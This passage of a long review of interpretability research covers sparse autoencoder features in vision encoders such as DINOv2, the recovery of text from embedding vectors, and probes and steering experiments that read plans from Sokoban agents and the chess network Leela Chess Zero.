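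Some of this agreement is built in, because limiting the available directions would make the runs more alike even if the features were no better. A test on collages gives more direct evidence of the features' quality. Each collage contained four objects from a known set, such as different gems, and the SAE had as many features as the set had objects. On DINOv2, the best feature for each object detected it with 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK. Photos are much less orderly than these collages, but the features in photos were often surprisingly specific. One was active for the shadows of dogs, and another for barbers but not their clients.

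Universal SAEs, also from 2025, learn one dictionary for several vision models, so researchers can look for the same feature in different encoders.

### What 32,000 features contained

*Into the Rabbit Hull* applied an archetypal SAE with 32,000 features to DINOv2, using 1.4 million images and allowing eight active features per position. To find out which features mattered, the researchers needed some kind of output, which DINOv2 lacks. They used linear probes for three tasks: classifying images, segmenting them and estimating depth. Because the SAE writes an activation as a sum of features, a probe's score is also a sum, to which feature i contributes on average

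(average strength of feature i) × (dᵢ · w)

where w is the probe's weight vector. This identifies the features that a probe can make use of. It doesn't show which ones DINOv2 itself relies on in later layers.

Some of the most important features for classification were what the researchers call "Elsewhere" concepts. In photos of rabbits, for example, one feature was active almost everywhere except on the rabbit, but this activation disappeared when the researchers masked the rabbit. The feature seems to mean that there is a rabbit elsewhere in the picture. Someone who looked only at where it was active would wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on grass or other background.

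All of the top 50 features for segmentation followed the outlines of objects. For depth, the researchers altered images to remove particular clues, such as shadows or fine texture, and recorded which features changed. They found three main groups of features, which responded to converging lines, shadows and abrupt changes in texture. Some features responded to more than one clue. DINOv2 was trained without any information about depth.

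This version of DINOv2 also has four registers, which are extra positions that don't correspond to any patch. Hundreds of features were active only in the registers, and they tended to concern properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur or lens distortion. People named these features by looking at example images, so the names are less certain than those of features the researchers tested by masking or altering images.

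### Directions or regions

SAEs are based on the linear representation hypothesis, in which each concept has its own direction, nearly at right angles to most others, and only a few concepts are active at once. The DINOv2 dictionary didn't fit this hypothesis very well. Many directions formed clusters, and some pairs were almost exact opposites, such as white shirts and black shirts. Three features, which marked the left, right and bottom of the image, were active across the whole dataset. Fel and colleagues note that the SAE itself may cause some of this structure, because it places more directions where activations vary most.

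They propose an alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It holds that an activation h is a sum of several weighted averages:

h = Σ_g Σⱼ z_gj · a_gj, with every z_gj ≥ 0 and Σⱼ z_gj = 1 for each group g

Each group g contains reference points a, called archetypes, and only a few groups contribute to any one activation. A patch of fur might be 90% rabbit and 10% fox in the animal group, entirely brown in the colour group and mostly fluffy in the texture group. An attention layer does this kind of calculation when it adds up the weighted averages from its heads.

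If the hypothesis is right, the rabbit archetype's share of an activation can't exceed 100%. Steering along a "rabbit" direction would therefore work only up to a point, beyond which increasing α would produce an activation that no image could. Researchers should instead move the activation towards the rabbit archetype and stop there.

The evidence is preliminary, as the paper stresses. With only ten archetypes per image, the researchers reconstructed that image's patches more accurately than the SAE did. The comparison favored the archetypes, because they only had to fit one image, while the SAE used the same dictionary for all of them. In another test, straight lines between two patches' activations quickly left the region where real activations lie, while paths made of several short segments stayed close to it. Other kinds of curved structure would produce the same result.

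Even if activations have this form, the activations of a single layer don't determine the groups. A regular hexagon, for instance, can be made by summing either two triangles or three line segments. Fel and colleagues think attention weights and earlier layers could supply the missing information.

### Using captions to score features

However researchers obtain a feature, they need to know whether anyone can understand it. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted a test from language models, the autointerpretability score. It assumes that a good explanation of a feature should make it possible to predict where the feature will be active. Their September 2026 version for images has five steps:

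1. Train an SAE on the activations of image patches.
2. Divide each image into a grid of 4 × 4 squares and have a vision-language model, LLaVA 1.5, describe the textures, shapes and colours in each square.
3. Find the ten images that activate a feature most. Show a language model the captions for five of them, along with the feature's activity in each square on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask what concept the feature represents.
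4. Give a language model this explanation and the captions for the other five images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activity in each square.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. The average over many features is the SAE's score.

The language model Gemma described one feature as responding to "green vegetation", and predictions based on this explanation had a correlation of 0.76 with the true values. When the researchers shuffled the captions, the average score of one SAE fell from 0.35 to about zero, which confirms that the predictions depended on the captions' content.

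The researchers tested three encoders: DINOv2, SigLIP (trained on captioned images, like CLIP) and a standard vision transformer. The images came from CUB, a collection of bird photos; 100 classes of ImageNet; and Caltech 101, a collection of photos of various objects. With three types of SAE, this gave 27 combinations, and they scored up to 200 features in each. The results for DINOv2 on ImageNet were as follows.

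| Type of SAE | Features active at once | Variance reconstructed | Monosemanticity score | Autointerpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 50% | 93% | 0.006 | 0.28 |
| TopK | 20% | 92% | 0.003 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 98% | 0.001 | 0.43 |

The vanilla SAE uses the loss described in the first section. The matching pursuit SAE picks features one at a time, choosing each to account for what the previous ones left over. The monosemanticity score is high if the images that activate a feature have similar vectors in a different encoder. All three SAEs reconstruct the activations well, but the two interpretability scores rank them differently.

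Chiaburu and colleagues also measured how far each dictionary's directions were from real activations, how similar its two most similar directions were (its coherence), and what share of feature pairs were ever active in the same image. Three pairs of standard metrics had correlations stronger than 0.6, although they write in their abstract that the standard metrics correlate neither with one another nor with the autointerpretability score. Two of the three correlations had the wrong sign. For example, sparser SAEs tended to have more similar directions, whereas the linear representation hypothesis leads one to expect sparse features to go with nearly perpendicular directions. The autointerpretability score had no strong correlation with any other metric, so none of them can replace it.

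The 27 combinations are not a very good sample for measuring correlations because they involve only three types of SAE. The share of feature pairs active together was also at or near its maximum in almost every case, so there was little variation to correlate with anything. Most of the SAEs were far from sparse. The TopK SAE used about 2,450 features per patch, compared with eight in the 32,000-feature dictionary. A feature that is active a fifth of the time would be hard to name, so the low scores may reflect these SAEs more than DINOv2.

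In the user study, 21 people did the explaining and predicting themselves, looking at the images instead of captions. They worked on two DINOv2 features, one for branches and one for water. The researchers kept the answers of the 16 who had given a usable description of at least one feature. Gemma's predictions were more accurate than the average participant's for both branches (0.66 versus 0.51) and water (0.88 versus 0.63). The researchers excluded six images in which the feature was completely inactive. Across the other 14, Gemma's accuracy and the participants' accuracy had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), which suggests that people and Gemma tend to be less accurate on the same images. Two features are too few to show whether the score ranks features, let alone SAEs, as people would.

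DINOv2 was trained without text, but a feature can score well only if LLaVA's captions mention whatever activates it and Gemma can describe the pattern in a sentence. Gemma would probably describe the "Elsewhere" feature for rabbits as "grass", because the captions for the squares where it is active would describe grass. A feature for thin outlines would also be at a disadvantage, since each captioned square covers about 16 of DINOv2's patches. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may result from problems with the captions or the language model.

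### Checking features against human labels

In June 2026, Klotz and colleagues published an evaluation that replaces the generated captions with concepts that people had already labelled, such as "striped breast" in CUB or "horse" in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. For each label, they find the feature that is active on the set of images closest to the labelled set. They then set aside the images it covers and look for another feature to cover the rest, using at most three features. If one feature is active for brown horses and another for white horses, the two together match "horse". The group counts as active when any of its features is active, so the method can't combine a feature for stripes with one for breasts to match "striped breast".

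A match could still be a coincidence, as in the tennis example. The researchers therefore used an image generator to edit one thing at a time. This gave them 2,933 pairs of bird photos that differ in one attribute and 2,534 pairs of scenes from which they had removed an object. If a bird's breast changes from solid to striped, the "striped" features should switch on and the "solid" ones should switch off. The score is

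score = Δ(added attribute) − Δ(removed attribute)

where Δ is the average change in whether the matching features are active. A perfect result for the birds would be 1 − (−1) = 2.

In tests on CLIP, the matching and editing scores fell sharply when the researchers replaced the trained SAE with an untrained one or with random activations, but the monosemanticity score barely changed. The monosemanticity score may therefore not measure interpretability very well, at least when averaged over a whole SAE, which could explain one of the missing correlations in the September study.

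Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits, and Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes for both CLIP and DINOv2. Their largest dictionary had 4,096 features and described whole images, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to the much larger dictionary for DINOv2's patches. On the bird photos, using groups of features instead of single features helped more in DINOv2 than in CLIP. Training without captions may produce features that correspond less neatly to the attributes people name. Such features would also do badly in this evaluation, because an SAE can only score well by finding concepts on the annotators' list.

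### Borrowing a language model's features

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid naming visual features at all. Researchers have already trained SAEs on the text activations of models such as Gemma and Llama, and Neuronpedia provides labels for their features. The method, VISTA, connects DINOv2 to one of these language models through a linear projector. Only the projector learns, and its loss has two parts:

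loss = error in predicting the text + average of ‖SAE(e) − e‖²

Here e is the activation of a visual token inside the language model, and the average is over tokens and selected layers. The second part is small only if the text SAE can reconstruct the visual token from features it learned on text. After training, a researcher can look up the labels of the most active features for a given patch.

With DINOv2 and a small Gemma model, the extra loss roughly tripled how often another language model judged that at least one of the top three labels described something in the image. When a label named an object in the image, the most active patch was inside that object's bounding box 93% of the time, compared with 20% for CLIP.

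The features could also change the language model's answers. Adding the "dog" direction to the patches showing a cat on a couch made the model describe a dog on a couch. In 100 test images, such replacements scored 1.46 out of 2, compared with 0.06 for a projector trained without the SAE loss. Removing objects worked almost as well, but removing the cat made the model describe a person sitting on the couch.

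DINOv2's weights didn't change, and CLIP went through the same training with the same language model, so the difference in location accuracy has to come from the encoders. DINOv2's patch vectors evidently encode what is where in the image, in a form that a linear projector can pass to the language model.

The concepts, however, mostly come from the language model. The loss rewards the projector for making visual tokens fit the text SAE, whether or not DINOv2 organises images in the same way. Without this loss, visual tokens resembled text only in the later layers of Gemma, and never in Llama. The steering experiments changed activations inside the language model, so they show how it uses the visual tokens, not how DINOv2 produced them. VISTA is therefore useful for finding out what a language model can get from DINOv2, but it is poorly suited to discovering concepts for which the text SAE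 has no feature. Kravets and colleagues expect rare concepts to activate broader, less precise features, and a feature that means "there is a rabbit, but not here" may have no counterpart in text.

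## Text embedding models: recovering words from a single vector

A text embedding model turns a passage of any length into one vector, called an embedding. A search engine stores the vector of every passage in advance, then returns the passages whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the query's. These passages may share no words with the query.

Training uses a contrastive loss, as CLIP's does, but both items in each pair are texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it. This loss doesn't require the model to produce words or preserve exact wording. But because the input was text, researchers can check a readout in words directly against it, which they couldn't do with DINOv2.

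### Guessing the text, then correcting the guess

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, set out to recover a whole text from its vector e. They assumed that they could run the embedding model on any text they liked, but couldn't see inside it. Their method, vec2text, has four steps:

1. A language model trained on pairs of vectors and texts writes a first guess from e alone.
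2. The embedding model turns this guess into a vector ê.
3. Another language model, the corrector, receives e, ê, the difference e − ê and the text of the guess, and writes a new guess.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, up to 50 times.

The difference e − ê tells the corrector in which direction the guess is off. In one example, the text was a sentence about the artist Nabo Gass:

| Guess | Born | Occupation | Similarity of ê to e |
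|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974, Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954, Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954, Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954, Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The third guess lacked only a comma.

On 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR, an open embedding model, 50 rounds recovered 41% of the texts exactly. Keeping several candidates in each round and continuing with those closest to e raised this to 92%. Without the re-embedding step, a corrector recovered only 4% of passages, compared with 52% for one trained with it in the same experiment. A decoder that works in a single pass can therefore miss most of what a vector contains. Starting from random tokens instead of a first guess worked almost as well.

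Longer texts were much harder to recover. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, exact recovery fell from 61% for passages averaging 32 tokens to 8% for those averaging 81. Zhao, He and colleagues (*Rep2Text*, 2025) saw a similar decline when they decoded single activations from ordinary language models. They recovered about half the tokens in 16-token passages, and in longer passages they lost the exact words sooner than the general meaning.

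*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) reports 94% in a repeat of the GTR experiment, close to the original 92%. The results for OpenAI's ada-002 are less certain, because the same paper reports only 5% for the short passages, compared with 61% originally.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (November 2026), Elaasar and Lopes applied vec2text to newer commercial models. They used 800 texts of each type, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows how many they recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces.

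| Type of text | GTR | Mistral's mistral-embed | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

These rates are far below 92%, probably in large part because the search was much less thorough, with at most five rounds and one candidate per round. Both commercial models were easier to invert than GTR on every type of text, although each result comes from a single training run.

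The differences between types of text are harder to interpret. The health-related texts are prompts that Elaasar and Lopes selected by keyword, not medical records. Many may follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of", which a language model could complete from a rough idea of the topic. The study had no control in which the decoder received the wrong vector, or none, so it didn't measure how much the decoder could guess. Guessing can't explain everything, since no language model would guess Nabo Gass's date of birth by chance.

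### Translating between embedding models

Vec2text needs access to the embedding model to create training pairs and to check each guess. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two newer methods that need less training data. ALGEN uses a few leaked vectors to fit a linear map into the space of a model the attacker controls. Zero2Text needs no leaked vectors in advance and fits its map while it generates candidate sentences. Both newer methods must still query the original model.

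Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed that requirement as well. Their method, vec2vec, starts with a large collection of vectors from an unknown model and a second model that the researcher can run freely. It learns to translate from the first model's space into the second's, without any text that both models have embedded. Small networks map the vectors of both models into a shared space and out again. Training favours translations that

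- another network can't tell apart from real vectors of the target model,
- return to the original vector when translated back, and
- preserve the similarity between any two vectors, so that F(u₁) · F(u₂) ≈ u₁ · u₂, where F is the translation.

This can work only if both models arrange texts in roughly the same pattern. Similarly, a person can line up two unlabelled maps of the same towns, even if one is upside down, as long as the distances between the towns match. Jha and colleagues call their version of this assumption the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, models trained with the same objective on the same kind of input will converge on a shared structure, even if their data and architectures differ, and a network can learn to translate between them without paired examples.

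Their results on Wikipedia text support the hypothesis. When they translated vectors from a model called Granite into GTR's space, the closest of 8,192 candidates was the right one 99% of the time. Before translation, the two models' vectors for the same text had a similarity of about zero.

The match was much worse for medical records, which were unlike the training data. Translations from GTR to another model, E5, matched the right record only 1% of the time, even though their average similarity to the right vector was 0.82. On the Wikipedia text, a baseline that never found the right match scored 0.83 for the same pair of models, so a high average similarity is weak evidence of a correct match here. Translations into CLIP's space matched the right vector at most 35% of the time, perhaps because CLIP also learned from images. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best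 of several attempts.

Even imperfect translations can leak information. The researchers translated the vectors of 50 company emails and applied an existing inversion method to the results. For the best pairs of models, GPT-4o judged that the output revealed something about the original email in as many as 80% of cases. If embedding models share a geometry, researchers could build a readout for one model and use it on others, but the results on medical records suggest that they would have to test it again on each new kind of text.

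### Restoring the discarded vocabulary

Many recent embedding models began as language models. Their developers removed the unembedding, the matrix that scores tokens, and combined the model's activations into one vector, for example by averaging them. Most then retrained the model with a contrastive loss. In *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024) multiplied the embeddings by the original unembedding to see which tokens scored highest. For the question "What diseases are parrots prone to?", the top tokens included "disease", "birds" and "suscept". They found that the top tokens were similarly related to the text in all eight models they tested, which varied in architecture and training method.

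Embeddings from the original language models also gave high scores to some relevant tokens, but words like "and" and "the" scored highly too. In most of the models, contrastive training mainly reduced the vectors' first principal component, the direction that accounts for most of their overall size. This direction mostly raises the scores of uninformative tokens. When Nie and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount of it from an original embedding, without retraining the model, relevant tokens scored highest.

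Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, found that removing such directions also makes the embeddings more useful. Filtering out the directions in the unembedding that contribute most to frequent tokens improved the embeddings' scores on a standard set of tasks by up to 14.1%.

The top tokens can also help explain a similarity score. Nie and colleagues compared three sentences: one about enjoying a film last night, one about not enjoying it, and one about having a great time at a film this afternoon. With no instruction, most of the top tokens were words like "movie", and the first sentence was closer to the second (0.82) than to the third (0.72). With an instruction to classify emotions, the top tokens became words like "joy" for the two happy sentences and "sad" for the other, and the first sentence was slightly closer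 to the third (0.83) than to the second (0.81). This is one small example, but a larger experiment also suggests that the tokens capture much of what matters for search. When Nie and colleagues replaced each document's vector with its scores for a few thousand top tokens, search quality was about 80% of the original.

The method mostly fails on smaller embedding models such as E5 and GTE. Nie and colleagues suggest that the embedding and the vocabulary are less closely related in these models because the final stage between them is more complicated.

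### Describing embeddings with features

Recovering a text from its vector shows that the vector contains the text's information, but not which parts of that information affect a search. Suppose a document has the vector (0.8, 0.6), where the first number represents a medical topic and the second a patient's name, and a query about the topic has the vector (1, 0). Inversion could recover both the topic and the name, but the document's similarity to the query, 0.8, comes entirely from the topic.

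Morris and colleagues found some evidence of such a difference when they added a little random noise to GTR's vectors. Search quality fell by only about 2%, while a score for overlap between the recovered and original wording fell to 13% of its previous value. Exact wording may depend on fine details of the vector that hardly affect search. Morris and colleagues hadn't trained vec2text on noisy vectors, though, and doing so might have made it more robust.

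Sparse autoencoders can break a similarity score into parts. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained one on the vectors that a search model called SimLM produced for 8.8 million passages and 500,000 queries. The autoencoder used about 32 features to represent each text, and a language model wrote the features' descriptions. For a passage about the cost of living in the 1960s, the strongest features included "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" and "Economic inflation definition and causes".

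In one test, human annotators saw the feature descriptions for a passage, along with each feature's strength, and had to pick the passage from a set of ten. They chose correctly for 94.3% of 600 passages. The other nine passages in each set were random, so knowing the topic would often have been enough.

In a second test, annotators saw a query, two passages and the features of all three, and predicted which passage SimLM would score as more similar to the query. They were right 90% to 94% of the time, depending on how the researchers chose the pairs. This comes closer to explaining the model's behaviour, but the annotators could also read the passages, so their accuracy doesn't show how much the features helped.

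The features also leave out part of what SimLM uses. When Park and colleagues searched with the reconstructed vectors, a score for how highly the right passage ranked fell from 0.411 to 0.328. Allowing 128 features per text instead of 32 raised the score to 0.371 but made the features harder to interpret. A language model picked out the one passage that didn't belong with a feature's other examples 76% of the time, down from 86% with 32 features. *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on individual layers of an embedding model from the Qwen family also largely preserved its search results.

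The features capture more than word matches. Park and colleagues built a search engine that compares only features, and it found some passages that keyword search had missed. One query used the word "womb" and the correct passage used "uterus", but both activated a feature labeled "Uterine anatomy and health significance".

### Removing features to test their effect

A feature that is active in both a query and a document may still contribute little to their similarity. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, where the features most strongly associated with a behaviour need not have the largest effect on it. In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested how much shared features contribute to similarity by removing their directions from a document's vector, rescaling the vector and remeasuring its similarity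 to the query.

Similarity fell on all seven datasets. Keeping only the shared features raised it, and so did removing features that were active in the document but not in the query. The toy example shows why some of this is expected. Removing the topic from (0.8, 0.6) reduces the similarity to 0, while removing the name and rescaling raises it to 1. A more informative result is that features chosen by Xetrieval changed the similarity more than the same number of features from an ordinary SAE.

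Xetrieval finds these features by first making parts of a document's meaning more explicit. A language model rewrites many training documents as summaries, statements of purpose, and questions and answers. Small networks then learn to predict each rewrite's vector from the original document's vector, and the SAE also extracts features from these predictions. For a question about Marx's account of profit and a passage on the same subject, the shared features Xetrieval found included "Surplus value and capitalist profit", while the ordinary SAE's were as vague as "Detailed explanations of concepts".

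However, that feature was active only in the predicted vectors, not in the document's original vector. The small networks may have made information in the original vector easier to find, or they may have added ideas that usually accompany the topic. The removal experiments support the chosen features as a group, but they don't show which explanation is correct for any single feature.

### Building embeddings from named features

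Researchers can also build an embedding from features that already have labels, rather than interpret an existing one. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit for this, first released in December 2025. The toolkit runs a document through the language model Llama 3.3 70B and records each SAE feature's highest activation in the text. The resulting vector has 65,536 numbers, most of which have a label such as "mentions of dogs".

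A user can then keep only the features related to tone, for instance, and group documents by tone instead of topic. Jiang and colleagues also used the vectors to compare collections of text. They found that the chatbot Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models, and confirmed the difference by having a separate language model check the responses. Finding such differences with the vectors cost between a half and an eighth as much as having a language model compare the texts directly.

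The labels can be wrong, and the researchers rewrote some of them before drawing conclusions. The vectors also describe how Llama represents a text, so they can't explain why a search engine built on a different embedding model returned a particular passage.

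## Sokoban and chess networks: reading plans from the squares of the board

A network's move in a board game, like a motor command, reveals little about the reasons behind it. But the board gives researchers a ready-made space for interpreting the network. The squares and the positions of the pieces are unambiguous, and the record of a finished game shows what happened on each square. Researchers can therefore train a probe on the network's activations to predict what will happen on a given square, then draw the predictions on the board to show the network's plan.

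### A label for every square

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes. The agent learned by trial and error and has no built-in component for predicting the results of its moves, so it wasn't obvious that it would plan.

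The agent uses a 2019 design called DRC. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, with each pass called a "tick". The layers keep their state from one move to the next, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square.

Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of two properties of each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each property can be up, down, left or right, or "never" if the move doesn't happen again. To get the correct labels, they let the agent finish the level and worked backwards through the recording.

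The probe for each property consists of five vectors of 32 numbers, one per label. It predicts the label whose vector has the highest dot product with the square's activation. With only 160 numbers, the probe is too simple to solve the puzzle itself, and probes trained on the board instead of the activations did far worse. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares barely helped, so the agent seems to store its plans for a square at that square. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, although an arrow was sometimes missing.

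At about the same time, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained similar probes on harder levels. They measured the probes' accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the true arrows and draws few false ones. The probe for boxes scored 86% and the one for the agent's own steps scored 72%. The box probe predicted more than 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance.

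### How the plan improves before the agent acts

If the agent works out its plan gradually, the arrows should become more accurate when it has more time. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the decoded plan became more accurate over those ticks. In individual levels, they saw paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In one level, the arrows first traced an obvious route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked.

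The decoded plans also helped explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan was worse when it began to circle, with an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in other episodes. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during the circle, compared with 0.60 for other steps. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The agent has apparently learned to walk in circles to gain time to compute before a push it can't undo.

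### Making the agent follow an edited plan

Researchers can also use the probe's vectors to change the agent's plan. Suppose a square's activation has only two numbers, (0.5, 2), and the probe's vectors are (2, 0) for "right" and (0, 1) for "never". The scores are 1 for "right" and 2 for "never", so the agent doesn't plan to push a box off this square. Adding the "right" vector changes the activation to (2.5, 2) and the scores to 5 and 2. If the agent uses this information, it should now plan to push a box to the right.

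Bush and colleagues tested this in levels designed with a short solution and a long one. Without edits, the agent takes the short one. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector to the square where the long route begins. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. They used 200 levels in which the agent had two possible paths and 200 in which a box did. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar length.

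| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's path: probe vectors | Box's path: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe's vectors clearly worked better than random ones, but the random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, so the probe's 56% success rate is less impressive than it would seem without this control. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route makes the network more likely to take the long one.

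These levels were also unusually easy to steer because each had a second solution. Taufeeque and colleagues edited single steps in standard hard levels, in about 24,000 test cases. Their box vectors changed the direction of a push as intended in 49% of cases. The rate rose to 83% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them. This measure allows for the agent's tendency to reject pushes that would get a box stuck. The vectors for the agent's own steps worked in only 7% of cases, or 21% by this measure, even though the probe that supplied them had an F1 score of 72%. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually went back to a better plan.

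### Reading the plan without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler representation that accounts for part of this gap. Each layer stores 32 numbers per square, one for each channel, and a channel holds the same kind of information for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand. In 20, a high value on a square meant that a box would leave that square in one direction. Another 10 did the same for the agent, and 29 combined several directions. The researchers call these 59 "path channels". They couldn't interpret 21 of the other 37.

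Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 58%, compared with 11% for the other 37 channels. Editing the channels directly also worked better than editing with the 2024 probes, succeeding in 86% of cases for boxes and 53% for the agent. According to the researchers, the probes had given weight to channels that tend to be active at the same time as the path channels. This helps a probe predict the plan, but part of an edit is wasted on those extra channels. The score for the agent is low because its channels matter only when it isn't pushing a box, and the test also included cases where it was.

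Once the researchers knew where the plan was, they could read from the network's weights how it is built:

1. The network activates a few path squares next to each box and target.
2. At each tick, the weights extend these paths by a few squares, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a path that leads into them and erase it, so another path can take its place.
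4. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Multiplying the extension weights by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, including the outer walls. The main elements also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

Researchers disagree about whether this counts as search. Bush and colleagues think the agent evaluates its plans, because it drops those that fail. The 2024 paper concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't compare the values of several plans, partly because a probe for such values had failed. The mechanism found in 2025 fits neither description perfectly. Paths compete, but the network doesn't seem to calculate their lengths. A short path usually wins because its two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make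 the agent take the longer of two paths.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is one of the strongest chess engines. It normally combines a neural network with a search program that tries out many continuations, but the network alone is also a strong player. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats the 64 squares as a language model treats tokens, and it outputs a probability for every legal move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network takes future moves into account without the search program.

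"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning line and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version didn't. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

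To test this, the researchers slightly altered each position, for example by removing a piece, so that Leela's choice changed but the weaker network was hardly affected. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, copying the activations for the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle, the most influential reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

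One attention head often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting this connection to zero had an effect large enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18% or less. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A probe given the first move's square predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

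The puzzles were a favourable sample, since the researchers kept only those that Leela solved and that probably required look-ahead. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, showed that the head Jenner and colleagues had found was most important in puzzles of this type. When the first three moves all landed on different squares, no single head had much effect.

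Cruz also found signs of the fifth move and weaker signs of the seventh. When two lines were about equally good, disrupting the third move of one often made Leela more likely to begin the other. This suggests Leela considers more than one continuation, a possibility Jenner and colleagues hadn't tested. However, Cruz can't rule out that the network is matching sophisticated patterns rather than planning.

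### Correct moves that disappear in the last layers

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the logit lens to Leela. They used the network's final stage to turn activations into probabilities for moves instead of words. Leela rescales its residual stream after every layer, so they couldn't skip the later layers completely. They set those layers' outputs to zero but kept the rescaling.

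This gave them a complete chess player for each layer, which they played against each other. The player from layer 5 had an Elo rating of 993, compared with 1,082 for layer 10 and 2,268 for the full network. In one puzzle, the top-ranked move across the layers was first a capture, then a check, then a quiet rook move, and only at the end the correct knight sacrifice.

Sometimes the reverse happened, and an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the full network played something else. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 such "forgotten puzzles" using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. Some of these could be lucky hits, since reading 15 layers gives 15 chances to find the right move, but in 63% of them the correct move was still the favourite just before the network's last step. The signs of look-ahead were also present, and a probe could predict the third move with up to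 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that Leela solved.

The correct move usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases Leela replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that the late layers favour safe play. They calculated a steering direction that makes Leela respond less to the opponent's threats and added it at layer 13. Leela then solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles.

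This supports their explanation, but the effect isn't specific to forgotten moves. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering also led Leela to solve 34% of those that no layer had solved, and to fail 129 that it had previously solved. Aggressive play tends to work well in puzzles, so a more aggressive player would do better on them anyway. Still, the forgotten puzzles are a problem for predicting a network's behaviour from its plan, because Leela played another move even though the correct continuation was decodable and measurably affected the output.

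### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

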